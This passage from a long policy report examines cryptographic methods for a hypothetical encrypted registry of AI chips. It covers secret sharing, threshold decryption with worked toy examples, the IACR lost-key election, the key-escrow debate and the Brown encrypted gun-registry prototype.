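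Boston's wage-gap study needed only addition, so it could use a much simpler system. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to compare men's and women's pay across the city, but at first no outside organisation would risk holding companies' salary data. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes a system in which employers enter their figures in a web browser. The system splits each number into a random mask and a masked figure. Boston University's server receives the masked figures, and the council receives the masks, encrypted so that the university cannot read them. Subtracting the sum of the masks from the sum of the masked figures gives the total pay for each group.

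In 2017 the system combined data from 114 companies on 166,705 employees, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. In that data, white women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned. The council still used the system for its 2023 measurement, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). In 2025 Massachusetts chose the university to build a similar platform for the whole state, where a new law requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data. The state's wage analysis was still in progress when *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* announced the choice.

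The same method could add up the 200 owners' chip holdings and compare the total with the number manufacturers had shipped. If the total fell short by 5,000, the regulator would know that chips were missing, but not whose or which ones. This is an attractive first step because owners would need only a browser and could go offline after submitting their figures.

### Comparing countries' trade records

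Five national statistical offices have tried something similar across borders through the UN PET Lab, a United Nations group that tests privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) on official statistics. The lab's first project compared import and export data from the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands to look for anomalies. These could come from fraud, bad record keeping or harmless re-exporting, according to an article on The Living Library. The pilot used trade data that was already public, on goods such as wood pulp and clocks. In January 2022 the lab demonstrated how researchers could "compute on trade data they cannot see", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *UN Global Expo Highlights UN Privacy-Enhancing Technology Lab Participation* (2022).

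The pilot provides limited evidence for MPC. *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, a British government collection of case studies, reports that the project ran the analysis inside a trusted execution environment and released only the results. The offices relied on protected hardware rather than splitting the data between servers. Because the data was public, the pilot also didn't test whether governments would contribute secret records.

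The lab has since worked on linking confidential datasets. The International Statistical Institute's programme for the 2025 World Statistics Congress (ISI, 2025) mentions "an experimental protocol for private linkage of sensitive international datasets" between statistical offices. Speakers at a June 2026 webinar were still presenting such methods as a way forward (Government Analysis Function, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These five countries are allies and were comparing data on wood pulp, so a chip registry shared between rival governments would be harder to arrange.

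### Collusion, lies and withdrawals

MPC protects the inputs only if certain parties do not pool what they know. In Boston, the university and the council could recover every company's figures by working together. With the three-server multiplication above, each server ends up with two of the three pieces, so any two hosts could reconstruct the inputs. The stored data is harder to steal. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that a thief with the data from two Sharemind servers would still have to trick the third into taking part in the analysis.

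In the student study, the hosts signed a contract not to collude. This is a reasonable safeguard between Estonian agencies that answer to the same courts. If the United States and China each ran a server, each would have to trust the third host not to collude with the other, and no court could enforce the contract.

The PSI design requires less trust in the regulator. Even if the regulator passed everything it received to the exporter, the exporter could not test new serial numbers against the data centre's list without the data centre's help. But the exporter could add guessed serial numbers to its own list at the start. A million random guesses among 10 billion plausible serial numbers would have only about a 10% chance of matching at least one of the data centre's 1,000 chips. Guesses from the range the manufacturer shipped that month would be much more likely to match. Requiring the manufacturer's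 signature on each serial number would prevent this guessing, if each firm also proved that its blinded values came from signed entries.

False inputs are a bigger problem for the regulator. The Estonian VAT test works partly because buyers declare their purchases to reclaim the tax on them, which exposes a seller that hid the sale. A data centre that has diverted 60 chips has no such reason to report the truth. It can copy all 1,000 serial numbers from the packing list into its record of chips received, and the lists will match. Matching therefore catches theft in transit and careless diverters, but not a buyer that lies consistently. It also fails if the exporter and the buyer agree to leave the same chips off both lists.

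Shell companies make such agreements easier. In Estonia, nearly two-thirds of the companies suspected of VAT fraud had no real business activity, according to the Cybernetica technical report. The regulator can compare the parties' inputs with a source that neither controls. In the VAT prototype, the tax board could check the hidden invoices against totals on the main tax return. A chip regulator could similarly use customs declarations or the carrier's records.

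If a party withdraws, the calculation usually stops. Bogdanov and colleagues present this as an advantage in the student study, because the finance ministry could end the use of its tax data by switching off its own server. For a chip regulator, it would be a problem if a data centre under suspicion could do the same. In the PSI protocol, the data centre could refuse to forward the exporter's values. The rules would need to treat this as a failed check, like an owner's refusal to open a commitment. If independent hosts ran the servers and the secret-sharing scheme tolerated one absence, no single firm could block the result after submitting its data.

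### Mistyped serial numbers and late shipments

Scrambled serial numbers don't show whether the originals were nearly identical. If a clerk types 4871 instead of 4817, the two entries produce unrelated values, so one chip appears as both a shipped chip that never arrived and a received chip that nobody sent. If one entry in a thousand had such an error, a registry of 10 million chips would produce 10,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, clearing them would take one official about a year. The Estonian Traders Association made the same complaint about the VAT law, predicting that tax officials would waste their time fixing human errors.

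Mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody can see the data. In the student study, a script treated missing income values wrongly, so most students appeared to have no income. Rerunning it took about six days of computation, and then an analyst used the old script by accident, which lost more than eight further days. Another mistake produced graphs that looked plausible, so the statisticians noticed it very late. By then the hosts were due to shut down the servers as agreed, and some of the graphs were unusable.

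Lapets and colleagues had a similar problem when they reused the Boston system for a survey of companies' spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. They converted everyone's data to a larger range without opening it, but doing so revealed that this company's figure was above the limit. They warn that recovery from an incorrect submission is often impossible.

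Firms can prevent most typing errors before the scrambling starts. They can scan barcodes instead of typing, and their software can remove spaces and hyphens and capitalize letters so that both sides enter the same string. A check digit, calculated from the other digits, catches any single wrong digit.

The regulator could also try approximate matching on the records that remain unmatched. For each unmatched twelve-digit serial number, both firms would submit twelve versions, each with a different digit blanked out. Two numbers that differ in only one digit would then have a version in common. However, manufacturers often number chips in sequence, so two genuine chips may differ only in their last digit. Approximate matching could pair a missing chip with the next one in the sequence and so hide a diversion. The regulator should use these matches to decide which records to inspect, not to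 close cases automatically.

Honest records also disagree because of timing and routing. The United Nations' *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) lists causes such as shipments that leave in one accounting period and arrive in the next, goods that spend months in customs warehouses, and goods that pass through third countries. According to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026), re-exports, which a country imports and then sends on, are the largest source of distortion in trade statistics, and countries usually do not report them. The OECD estimates the missing flows and assigns them to the country that made the goods.

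Statisticians can work with such estimates because they need only totals, but a regulator looking for 60 particular chips cannot. The regulator would need records from distributors and warehouses as well as the exporter and the data centre, and a deadline after which a chip in transit counts as missing. A short deadline would produce many false alarms, while a six-month deadline would cover most warehouse delays but give a smuggler that long to resell the chips.

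## Who can open an encrypted record, and how many must agree?

If a comparison of lists shows that 60 chips are missing, investigators will want to read the data centre's entries for that shipment. A court can order this, but somebody must be able to decrypt them. A regulator with the key can read the whole registry without an order, while an owner who has the only key can block an investigation in which it is the suspect. Threshold encryption splits the key into shares held by separate organisations, called custodians, and sets how many of them must act together to decrypt an entry.

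### A key hidden on a straight line

With additive sharing, the method used above for joint calculations, losing one piece destroys the secret. Adi Shamir's 1979 method needs only some of the pieces to recover it. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each piece is a point on that line, and any two are enough to find the secret.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to use it. Arithmetic wraps around at 11, like the exponents in the earlier toy group. A dealer picks a random slope, 3, and gives each custodian a different point on the line y = 7 + 3x.

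| Custodian | Calculation | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

A straight line changes by the same amount at every step, so custodians 1 and 2 can find the key, which is the line's value at zero, by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. This gives 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Custodians 2 and 3 use different multipliers, 3 and −2, and get 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key, exactly one slope would produce a share of 10. To require three custodians, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line.

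A careless or dishonest dealer could hand out shares that do not all lie on the same line. CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography I* describes a check for this, in which the dealer publishes g raised to each number that defines the line. With g = 2 and multiplication modulo 23, the dealer publishes 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8. Custodian 2 then checks that 2 raised to its share equals 13 × 8², and both come to 4.

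### Decrypting without assembling the key

If the custodians pooled their shares of the key, whoever collected them could read every record from then on. Threshold decryption avoids this. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties carry out a cryptographic operation without ever combining the key in one place.

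The public key in the example is 2⁷, or 13. Suppose the owner wants to encrypt the number 3. In a real system this number would be a random symmetric key that encrypts one chip's entry.

1. The owner picks a random number, 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. It also raises the public key to the same power, which gives 13⁴ = 18, and multiplies 3 by this mask to get 8. It stores 16 and 8.
2. After a court order, custodian 1 raises 16 to the power of its share, 10, and gets 13. Custodian 2 raises 16 to the power 2 and gets 3. These results are called partial decryptions.
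3. The investigator combines them with the same multipliers as before, now used as exponents. 13² ÷ 3 = 18, which is the mask.
4. The investigator divides 8 by 18 and gets 3.

In a full-sized group, nobody could work out a custodian's share from its partial decryption. The result also opens only this entry out of 10,000,000, provided the owner uses a different symmetric key for each entry. If the owner used one key for all 50,000 of its chips, a court order about a single chip would expose the entries for all of them. To guard against false partial decryptions, each custodian attaches a proof, similar to Schnorr's, that it used its correct share.

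### Creating, renewing and reassigning shares

The dealer in this example knew the key, which makes the dealer a target. The custodians can avoid needing a dealer if each chooses a line, sends every custodian their value on it, and adds up the values they receive. Suppose they choose 2 + 5x, 4 + 6x and 1 + 3x. Custodian 1 gets the values 7, 10 and 4, which add up to 21, or 10 modulo 11. The three lines add up to 7 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11, so all three custodians end up with the shares in the table. None of them sees the key, 7. They get the public key by multiplying 2², 2⁴ and 2¹, which gives 128, or 13 modulo 23.

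Custodians can also renew their shares without changing the key. Together they create a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, and add it to the old one. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6. The new shares still lead to 7, so owners do not have to re-encrypt anything. But if a thief combines custodian 1's old share with custodian 2's new one, the result is 10 instead of 7. The thief would have to steal two shares between one renewal and the next. This helps against what Brandão and Peralta call a "mobile" attacker, who takes over one party after another. Renewal works only if every custodian deletes its old share, including any backups, but no custodian can prove to the others that it has done so.

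To replace a custodian, enough existing custodians to meet the threshold split their shares among the new group. Each member of that group combines the pieces it receives into a share on a new line. The departing custodian doesn't have to take part, so the method works even if it has gone bankrupt or lost its share. The NIST call asks designers to discuss this kind of recovery but does not require them to build it.

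### How many custodians should have to agree?

A higher threshold makes theft harder and accidental loss more likely. Suppose there are five custodians, each with a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of losing its share, and that all these events are independent.

| Custodians needed | Chance that an attacker can read the records | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
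| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Because a registry has to last for years, replacing lost shares is more important than it appears from the table. If each custodian has a 5% chance of losing its share each year and nobody replaces lost shares, a 3-of-5 registry has about a 32% chance of being unreadable after ten years. If the custodians check and replace shares annually, the chance falls to about 1.2%. They could check the shares by jointly decrypting a dummy record on a fixed date.

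The calculations assume that custodians fail independently, which is often false. If there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in software used by all five exposes every share, the chance of a breach in the 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and raising the threshold to five would hardly reduce it. NIST noted in 2019 that the security of threshold schemes depends on their implementation as well as their theory.

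Cloud providers create a similar problem. If three custodians rent servers from the same company, one of its administrators may be able to reach all three shares. A government with three custodians on its territory could likewise order them all to cooperate and keep quiet. Custodians therefore need different software, hosts and legal systems. This is expensive, and using different software means writing and auditing the same program more than once.

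A simple count also may not suit rival governments. If the United States and China each appointed three custodians and any four could decrypt, either side would need only one defector from the other. Brandão and Peralta also accept schemes with other rules about who must take part. For instance, the key could be the sum of two random halves, with each country's three custodians sharing one half under a 2-of-3 rule. Decryption would then need two custodians from each side. Under the 5% assumptions, the chance of a breach would be about 0.005% and the chance of losing the records about 1.4%. But this rule, like any that requires both governments' consent, would let China veto an investigation of a Chinese owner and the United States veto one of an American owner.

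### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptography, lost the result of its leadership election in this way in 2025. IACR (2025) had announced that it would use Helios, an online voting system that encrypts votes. Turner (2025) reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and all three had to take part in decrypting the tally. Two did, but the third had lost his part of the key.

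The association confirmed this in a statement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. It blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that it had required all three trustees so that no two could collude. Turner reports that the association cancelled the result and scheduled a new vote for 21 November to 20 December, with a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. Moti Yung, the trustee who lost his key, resigned.

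Under the 5% assumptions, moving from a 3-of-3 scheme to a 2-of-3 scheme cuts the chance that a record becomes unreadable from 14% to 0.7%, but raises the chance of a breach from about 0.01% to 0.7%. Commenters on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) noticed that the new 2-of-3 rule allows the collusion that the old 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent. One proposed a 3-of-5 scheme, which would tolerate two lost keys and still resist two colluding trustees.

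The mistake is easy to repeat because many systems do require every share. *draft-hallambaker-threshold*, a proposed internet specification for threshold decryption, describes requiring every share as the usual arrangement and 2-of-2, where there are two shares and both are needed, as the most common case.

An association that loses its key can rerun its election, but a registry would have to ask owners to encrypt their records again under a new key. The owners' earlier cryptographic commitments would reveal any changes to the records. But an owner under investigation could claim to have lost its copy of the records, leaving the regulator unable to read the ones it most wanted to see.

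### Threshold systems in use

IACR has successfully used the Helios voting system before, including in an election with 645 votes (IACR, 2022). A registry's custodians would need to keep their keys safe for years and open individual records on request, whereas trustees in such an election keep theirs safe for only a few weeks and decrypt one tally.

Cryptocurrency firms have much more experience with shared keys, although they use them to sign payments rather than to decrypt records. Fireblocks' *Call for U.S. Guidelines on Advanced Digital Security* (2025) claims that such methods have secured trillions of dollars over almost a decade. Fireblocks sells this technology and was asking the US government to support standards for it, so its figures need independent confirmation. Even if they are right, a payment firm uses its shares constantly and would quickly notice a missing one, whereas a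 registry's custodians might go months without a court order and would need regular tests to notice.

NIST has no standard for threshold decryption yet. On 20 January 2026, it published its final call for designs, to collect specifications and open-source code that experts can examine. By October, it had received 60 outlines in three rounds. About two-thirds cover digital signatures, and only seven list public-key encryption among their categories. The original deadline for complete packages was 19 October, but as of late November NIST had not confirmed a new one. Brandão and Peralta expected a first report in about 2027, which would assess the designs rather than set a standard. A registry built before then would have to rely on published research and its own auditors.

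### The dispute over government access keys

Governments and cryptographers have argued since the 1990s about whether the state should be able to decrypt private messages. *Encapsulated Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) describes the proposals of that time. The United States allowed the export of encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A graphics card that tries a billion keys a second could now search all the possible keys in 18 minutes. The main alternative was key escrow, in which users deposit their keys with the authorities or split them among several trustees. Bellare and Goldwasser objected that escrow relies entirely on the authority and its trustees to follow the rules. A trustworthy government might also be replaced by one that used the stored keys to read everyone's mail.

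*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security researchers, made the best-known case against government access to encrypted data. It argued that such access would stop messaging services from deleting keys after use, a practice that protects old messages if someone later breaks in. Access would also make software more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and create stores of keys that attract criminals and foreign spies. The researchers also asked which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide.

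The objection about deleting keys hardly applies to chip records, because a regulator must be able to read a registry entry years later, whereas a message only has to reach its recipient. The objection about complexity is weaker than it is for messages, because a registry would be one specialised system for 200 owners rather than an addition to every phone and messaging app. Complexity is still a concern, though, as the two flaws in Solana's proof program show.

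Adding access keys to encrypted messages weakens their protection, because only the sender and recipient could otherwise read them. Threshold encryption instead strengthens the protection of chip records by requiring several custodians to agree before a record is opened, since a regulator would otherwise probably keep a list it could read. An owner that would otherwise not have to report its chips at all doesn't gain this benefit.

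The other objections apply in full. Anyone with enough shares could open the records of all 200 owners, which makes the custodians an obvious target. An international registry would have to settle which courts may order a decryption. A future government could replace the custodians or change the law they work under.

### Making mass decryption expensive or visible

To limit misuse, Bellare and Goldwasser proposed putting each user's key in a "time capsule" that takes a set amount of computation to open. Trustees hold pieces of the capsule and can check at the start that it contains the right key and will take the claimed amount of computation to open. If they later hand over their pieces, the authority must still do that computation, which is feasible for a few suspects but not for a whole population.

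Adi Shamir had suggested a simpler version in which users deposit all but a few bits of each key and the authority searches for the rest. Bellare and Goldwasser listed three drawbacks. The most fundamental was that the authority might find the missing bits faster than by trying every combination, because a key's structure can allow shortcuts. The authority also could not verify that the deposited bits were genuine. In some variants, it could search for the missing bits before it had the deposited ones, and so prepare for mass decryption in advance. With the time capsule, nobody can begin the search until enough trustees have cooperated.

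This would work less well for chips. Suppose one graphics card takes a day to open each capsule, at a cost of $48. Opening all 10 million entries would cost $480 million and take one card about 27,000 years. But an attacker with 50,000 cards could finish in 200 days, and the organisations most interested in a chip registry may well have that many. The attacker also wouldn't need every entry. If the encrypted entries were grouped by site, opening one from each of 1,000 data centres would reveal all the addresses for $48,000. The time capsule's check on its contents is more useful, because it would stop an owner from depositing a key that doesn't work.

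Another response is to make secret access visible. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues including Goldwasser, proposes a public log for sealed surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to their actions. They use zero-knowledge proofs to show that these actions are consistent with one another, and multiparty computation to produce statistics about the orders.

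A registry could adapt this as follows.

1. The court publishes a commitment to its order, which names the entries to open, and sends the order itself to the custodians.
2. Each custodian checks that the order matches the published commitment, then sends its partial decryption to the investigator.
3. The custodians add a note to the log with the number of entries they opened.
4. After a fixed period, such as two years, the court must open the commitment or publish a reason for the delay.

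The owners could see how many entries the authorities opened each year, but not which owners were under investigation. However, in a 3-of-5 scheme, three colluding custodians could decrypt every entry without publishing anything in the log. If at most two custodians were dishonest, any decryption would need at least one honest custodian, which would refuse to act without a published commitment.

### Copies that a quantum computer could read later

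A spy who steals the encrypted registry can keep it until somebody builds a large quantum computer. In the toy example, the spy could then use that computer to work out the secret key, 7, from the public key, 13. The spy would not need any custodian's share, so a threshold of five would offer no more protection than a threshold of one. Renewing the shares would not help, because the key stays the same. Changing the key would protect only records that the spy had not already copied.

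How much this matters depends on how long the records stay sensitive. If a chip is in service for six years, its location in 2027 will be of little use to a smuggler in 2040. But data-centre buildings last much longer, and the history of a country's purchases could interest an intelligence service for decades. According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption standards by 2035. A registry that started with those standards in 2027 would therefore have to replace them within eight years anyway, or keep them only as part of a hybrid, which stays secure if either its old or its quantum-resistant part does.

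Four of the outlines that NIST received, Amber, Adamas, THQC and Kea, propose threshold decryption or related methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Amber and Adamas use lattices, the mathematics behind SimplePIR's noisy equations. The noise makes sharing harder, because a partial decryption can reveal something about a custodian's share unless the custodian adds more noise to hide it. Cini, Lai and Woo write in an abstract on IACR's news page (2025) that existing lattice schemes have at least one of several drawbacks, such as large partial decryptions or security proofs that cover only weaker attackers. In some schemes, partial decryptions grow with the number of custodians, which would matter less for five custodians than for thousands.

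A registry might not need any of these new schemes. Shamir's method does not rely on a mathematical problem that a faster computer could solve, so too few shares reveal nothing even to a quantum computer. An owner could encrypt each entry with a separate 256-bit symmetric key, split that key into shares for five custodians, and send each share using the custodian's ordinary quantum-resistant public key. NIST already has a standard for this last step, ML-KEM. When a court ordered an entry opened, three custodians would give their shares for that entry to the investigator, who would combine them into a key that opens only that entry.

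Each custodian would have to store 10 million shares instead of one, which takes 320 megabytes, and renew them all periodically. Checking that owners deal valid shares is harder. The check that CertiK describes publishes g raised to the power of the secret, from which a quantum computer could recover the secret. The custodians could instead ask each owner to deal some spare keys, and open a random selection of them before the owner used the rest. This test would probably catch an owner that dealt many bad shares, but could easily miss one that spoiled the shares for just a few entries.

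## Has anyone designed a complete registry this way?

In 2021, a team at Brown University designed and tested an encrypted national gun registry for the United States. The systems described so far each do one job, such as a lookup or a sum. The gun registry combines several of the same methods to add, search and release records, which makes it the closest precedent for a complete chip registry. According to Brown University's *Brown researchers explore possibilities for an ultra-secure gun registry*, Seny Kamara, Tarik Moataz, Andrew Park and Lucy Qin developed it after Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked for ideas.

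Wyden's office was drafting a bill under which counties could choose to register their residents' guns and withdraw at any time. Police could then trace a gun from a crime scene by its serial number. But many gun owners would see a readable national list as a first step towards confiscation. Chip owners and regulators have a similar disagreement, although chip owners mainly fear spies and competitors.

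### A directory and many small databases

Gun owners in a participating county would give a local official the make, model, calibre and serial number of each gun, along with their own registration number. The county's encrypted database would sit on state servers or in the cloud, and only the local official would know the key, according to the team's description quoted in *Hi-Tech Licensing and Registration is Still Just Licensing and Registration* (2021), a critique by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA).

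An officer with a serial number would not know which county to ask, so the design adds a global directory that links each serial number to a county. The officer would search the directory and then ask the county for the full record.

| Part | What it holds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Global directory | An encrypted entry linking each serial number to a county | Authorised searchers, with the help of both custodians |
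| Two custodians | One share each of the directory's key | Neither can decrypt anything alone |
| County database | Encrypted records of the county's guns | The local official, and searchers whom the official allows |
| Backups | Shares of the county's key | They stand in for an official who is unavailable |

The team suggested choosing custodians with opposing views, such as the NRA and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Brown Alumni Magazine. Gun owners might trust the NRA not to help the government misuse the directory. Rivals are unlikely to collude, but either could stop every search by refusing to take part. If each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of losing its share, as assumed earlier, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of getting both shares, but there is nearly a 10% chance that nobody can search the directory.

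### How to search encrypted records

According to the abstract for a seminar at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the registry combines secret sharing and multiparty computation with structured encryption. Structured encryption scrambles a data structure, such as a dictionary or an index, but keeps it searchable. Someone with the key can produce a token for a specific search. The server uses the token to find the matching entry and returns it, still encrypted.

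In the simplest version, the key holder uses a secret key to turn each serial number into a random-looking label. The server stores a table of labels, each with an encrypted value beside it. The token for a search is the label, so the server can look up the right row directly.

An index allows other kinds of search. A chip owner's index might have the heading "site: Johor", followed by the row numbers of the chips at that site. The owner would scramble the heading and encrypt the row numbers. The server could then find all the chips at one site without learning which site it was.

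Anyone who holds the directory's key can make a token for any serial number, so the design splits the key between two custodians. A chip registry could get the same effect with the oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) from the customs example, and the version below uses it as a simpler substitute for the Brown team's protocol. The secret key in the toy group was 5. Suppose one custodian now holds 2 and the other holds 3, which add up to 5. An owner adds a chip as follows.

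1. The owner blinds the serial number, as the customs officer did, and sends the result, 12, to both custodians.
2. The first custodian returns 12², which is 6 modulo 23. The second returns 12³, which is 3.
3. The owner multiplies the replies to get 18 and removes the blinding to get 13. This is the same result that a single custodian with the key 5 would have given.
4. The owner hashes 13 in two different ways to get a label and an encryption key. It encrypts its own name with that key and sends the label and the encrypted name to the server.

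To find the owner of a stray chip, a customs officer blinds its serial number and carries out the same exchange with the custodians. The officer gets the same label and key, sends the label to the server, and decrypts the name that comes back. Neither custodian sees the serial number or can test guesses alone, but together they could test every plausible serial number.

### What the prototype achieved

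The Brown team tested its prototype on synthetic data. The table scales the results to the illustrative registry of 10 million chips and 200 owners.

| Task | Prototype | Chip registry at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the county for one serial number | 247 milliseconds, with 400 million entries | About the same |
| Storing the directory | 110 gigabytes | 2.75 gigabytes |
| Adding entries to the directory | 2,627 seconds for 10,000 | About a month for 10 million |
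| Retrieving full records | About a minute for 100 | About 8 hours for an owner's 50,000 |
| Sending data for the additions and searches | About $80,000 for 400 million guns | About $2,000 |

Searches take about the same time in small and large directories because the server doesn't scan the entries. Most of the work is the joint calculation between the custodians.

Additions are the slowest part. Each takes 0.264 seconds, so one pair of custodians would need 31 days to add 10 million records. This is tolerable for a one-time job, and each custodian could run ten machines in parallel to finish in about three days. After that, if owners bought 3 million chips a year, a day's additions would take about 36 minutes. The OPRF version would be much faster, because each custodian performs only one exponentiation per chip. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, the whole registry would take 17 minutes.

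The $80,000 estimate assumes a price of $10 per terabyte, which implies that the custodians exchange about 20 megabytes per gun. That price may be too low if the custodians use different cloud companies, as they should so that they fail independently. Google's password service, described earlier, works out to about $105 per terabyte sent. At that price, the gun registry would cost about $840,000 and the chip registry $21,000. Both amounts are too small to determine whether a government builds a registry.

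Storage would also be cheap, at less than $1,000 a year for each county database and less than $500 for the directory, according to Brown University. These figures cover computing but not the officials, auditors and support staff that a working registry would need.

The results for county databases are weaker evidence than those for the directory. The team assumed in its headline figures that the largest county has 50 million records, but it tested local databases with at most 100,000. This gap matters less for chips, because the average owner in the illustrative registry has 50,000 chips. An owner with a million chips would still be well outside the tested range.

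A more serious limit is that the design is secure only against semi-honest parties. A custodian that broke the rules could send a wrong reply that made a search for a diverted chip find nothing. In the OPRF version, the proofs of correct key use described earlier would prevent this. The server could also falsely claim that an entry did not exist. To expose such a claim, the registry could publish a commitment to the table and require the server to prove its answers against it.

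### What the server can still see

The server's operator can't read the entries, but can see when they are searched or updated. With structured encryption, searching for the same serial number twice normally produces the same token. If customs officers in two ports look up the same chip a week apart, the operator can tell that both searches hit the same row. The operator could also use the timing of updates to estimate how often chips change hands.

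Searches of an owner's database reveal more, because the server sees how many encrypted records match each search, and which ones. If the same 8,000 records keep coming up together, they probably describe one site or one model of chip. The number of new records shows roughly how fast the owner is buying. Someone who knows some of the hidden information from other sources can sometimes use such patterns to work out the rest.

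The server may also be able to link a row to its owner from the source of the upload. It could then identify whose chip an officer was asking about, even though it could not decrypt the name. This would matter more with 200 chip owners, some of whom foreign intelligence services will be watching, than with thousands of counties. Owners could upload through a relay that mixes their entries, like the relays that hide phones' addresses in Apple's caller lookup.

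Structured encryption accepts this leakage in return for speed. Private information retrieval (PIR) hides which row a search touches, but the server must read the whole database for each search. At 10 gigabytes a second, one processor core would need 11 seconds to read the gun directory, but only about 0.3 seconds to read the chip directory. The chip directory is therefore small enough for PIR, which would avoid revealing repeated searches. Structured encryption would be more useful inside the owners' databases, where investigators may want to search by site or date.

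### Which of the four queries it answers

The gun registry was designed to trace one gun at a time, so it works well for the first of the regulator's questions. An officer can check a single serial number and learn who registered it, not just whether anyone did. If the directory has no entry, the officer knows that nobody in the system registered the chip, but not whether the chip is missing or its owner never took part.

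The registry cannot test an owner's total against a limit. An official could count the records that a broad search returns, but this would reveal the inventory that the encryption was meant to hide. Each owner would need to add a commitment to its records and a range proof on the total.

The design also does not reconcile several parties' records. The directory shows where a gun is registered, but does not compare the manufacturer's shipping list with the buyer's receipts. If two owners registered the same chip, the server could detect the conflict because both registrations would produce the same label, as long as it kept both entries instead of replacing the old one. Finding 60 chips that nobody registered would still need private set intersection.

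The design only partly answers the fourth question, how to open a record under legal authority. A county official can release a record to an investigator but could also refuse, even under a court order. For chips, the threshold encryption described in the previous section would work better, because no single custodian could block the release.

If each chip owner, rather than a county, held the key to its records, an owner under investigation would control the evidence. If each country held the keys for owners on its territory, an American officer who found a chip registered in Malaysia would have to ask a Malaysian official for the record, and Malaysia could protect a favoured company by refusing. This resembles how governments already request evidence from each other, and it may be the most that rival governments would accept.

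### A public log for voter rolls

Encryption doesn't let owners detect whether somebody has altered or deleted their records. A later design for voter registration, VRLog, addresses this problem by adding a public log to a state's existing voter database (Fábrega, Cable and colleagues, 2025, *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems*). The log records every registration, change and deletion, but encrypts the sensitive fields. Voters can check their own entries, and anyone can check that officials haven't changed or removed earlier entries.

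Fábrega and colleagues cite credible reports that groups linked to the Russian and Iranian governments broke into American state voter databases in 2016 and 2020, although there is no evidence that anyone has altered records on a large scale. Fábrega's team built VRLog in just over 1,000 lines of code on top of Trillian, existing software for Merkle-tree logs. VRLog can handle tens of millions of records on ordinary hardware, which is more than the illustrative registry needs.

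A chip registry could use a similar log to let owners detect false transfers, such as an intruder reassigning 500 of their chips to another company. But VRLog deliberately makes patterns of activity public so that people can spot an unusually large purge of voters. In a chip registry, the same feature would publicly reveal that somebody had just registered 20,000 processors. To hide this, the regulator would have to restrict access to the log, or owners would have to add dummy entries.

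VRLog does not remove the readable list either, because election officials keep their existing database. Fábrega and colleagues chose this design partly because the 16 experts they consulted, including nine current or former election officials, stressed that a new system must work alongside existing paper and digital processes. Election offices are short of money and staff, and their officials are generalists, so they favour small changes. Officials at an export-control office with ten extra staff would probably favour small changes too.

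### Is an encrypted registry still a registry?

Gun-rights groups rejected the Brown design as soon as it appeared. *Democrat Senator Working On Encrypted Gun Registry Bill* (2021), published on the gun-rights website Bearing Arms, accepted that the system was technically feasible but argued that compulsory registration is itself an intrusion. On this view, how the government stores the data matters less, because officials can abuse any registry they are able to use.

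NRA-ILA set out the objection in more detail, arguing that every registry relies on the good faith of the people who run it and that local officials are as prone to bad motives as federal ones. It also expected the law to change once the database existed. Its main example is New York City, which began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, banned many semi-automatic firearms in 1991, and then used its records to tell owners to remove, disable or surrender them. This is an advocacy group's account, but it describes a kind of misuse that encryption cannot prevent, because authorised officials would be making authorised searches under a new law.

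The designers answered that counties would stay in control. Kamara told Brown University that a county official who wanted to quit could pull the hardware key out of a laptop, after which "nothing works". The county decides which searches to allow, and a federal agency that seized the servers would get only encrypted data. NRA-ILA replied that the counties most hostile to guns would be the ones to join, so their residents could expect little protection. It added that federal funding gives Washington considerable influence over local governments.

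Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different things. The encryption protects gun owners from a thief, a curious administrator or an agency that wants to copy the entire list, but it gives them little protection from a county that cooperates with a policy they oppose. The team conceded part of this in a warning, quoted by NRA-ILA, that officials can use privacy technology "as cover to request access to more data".

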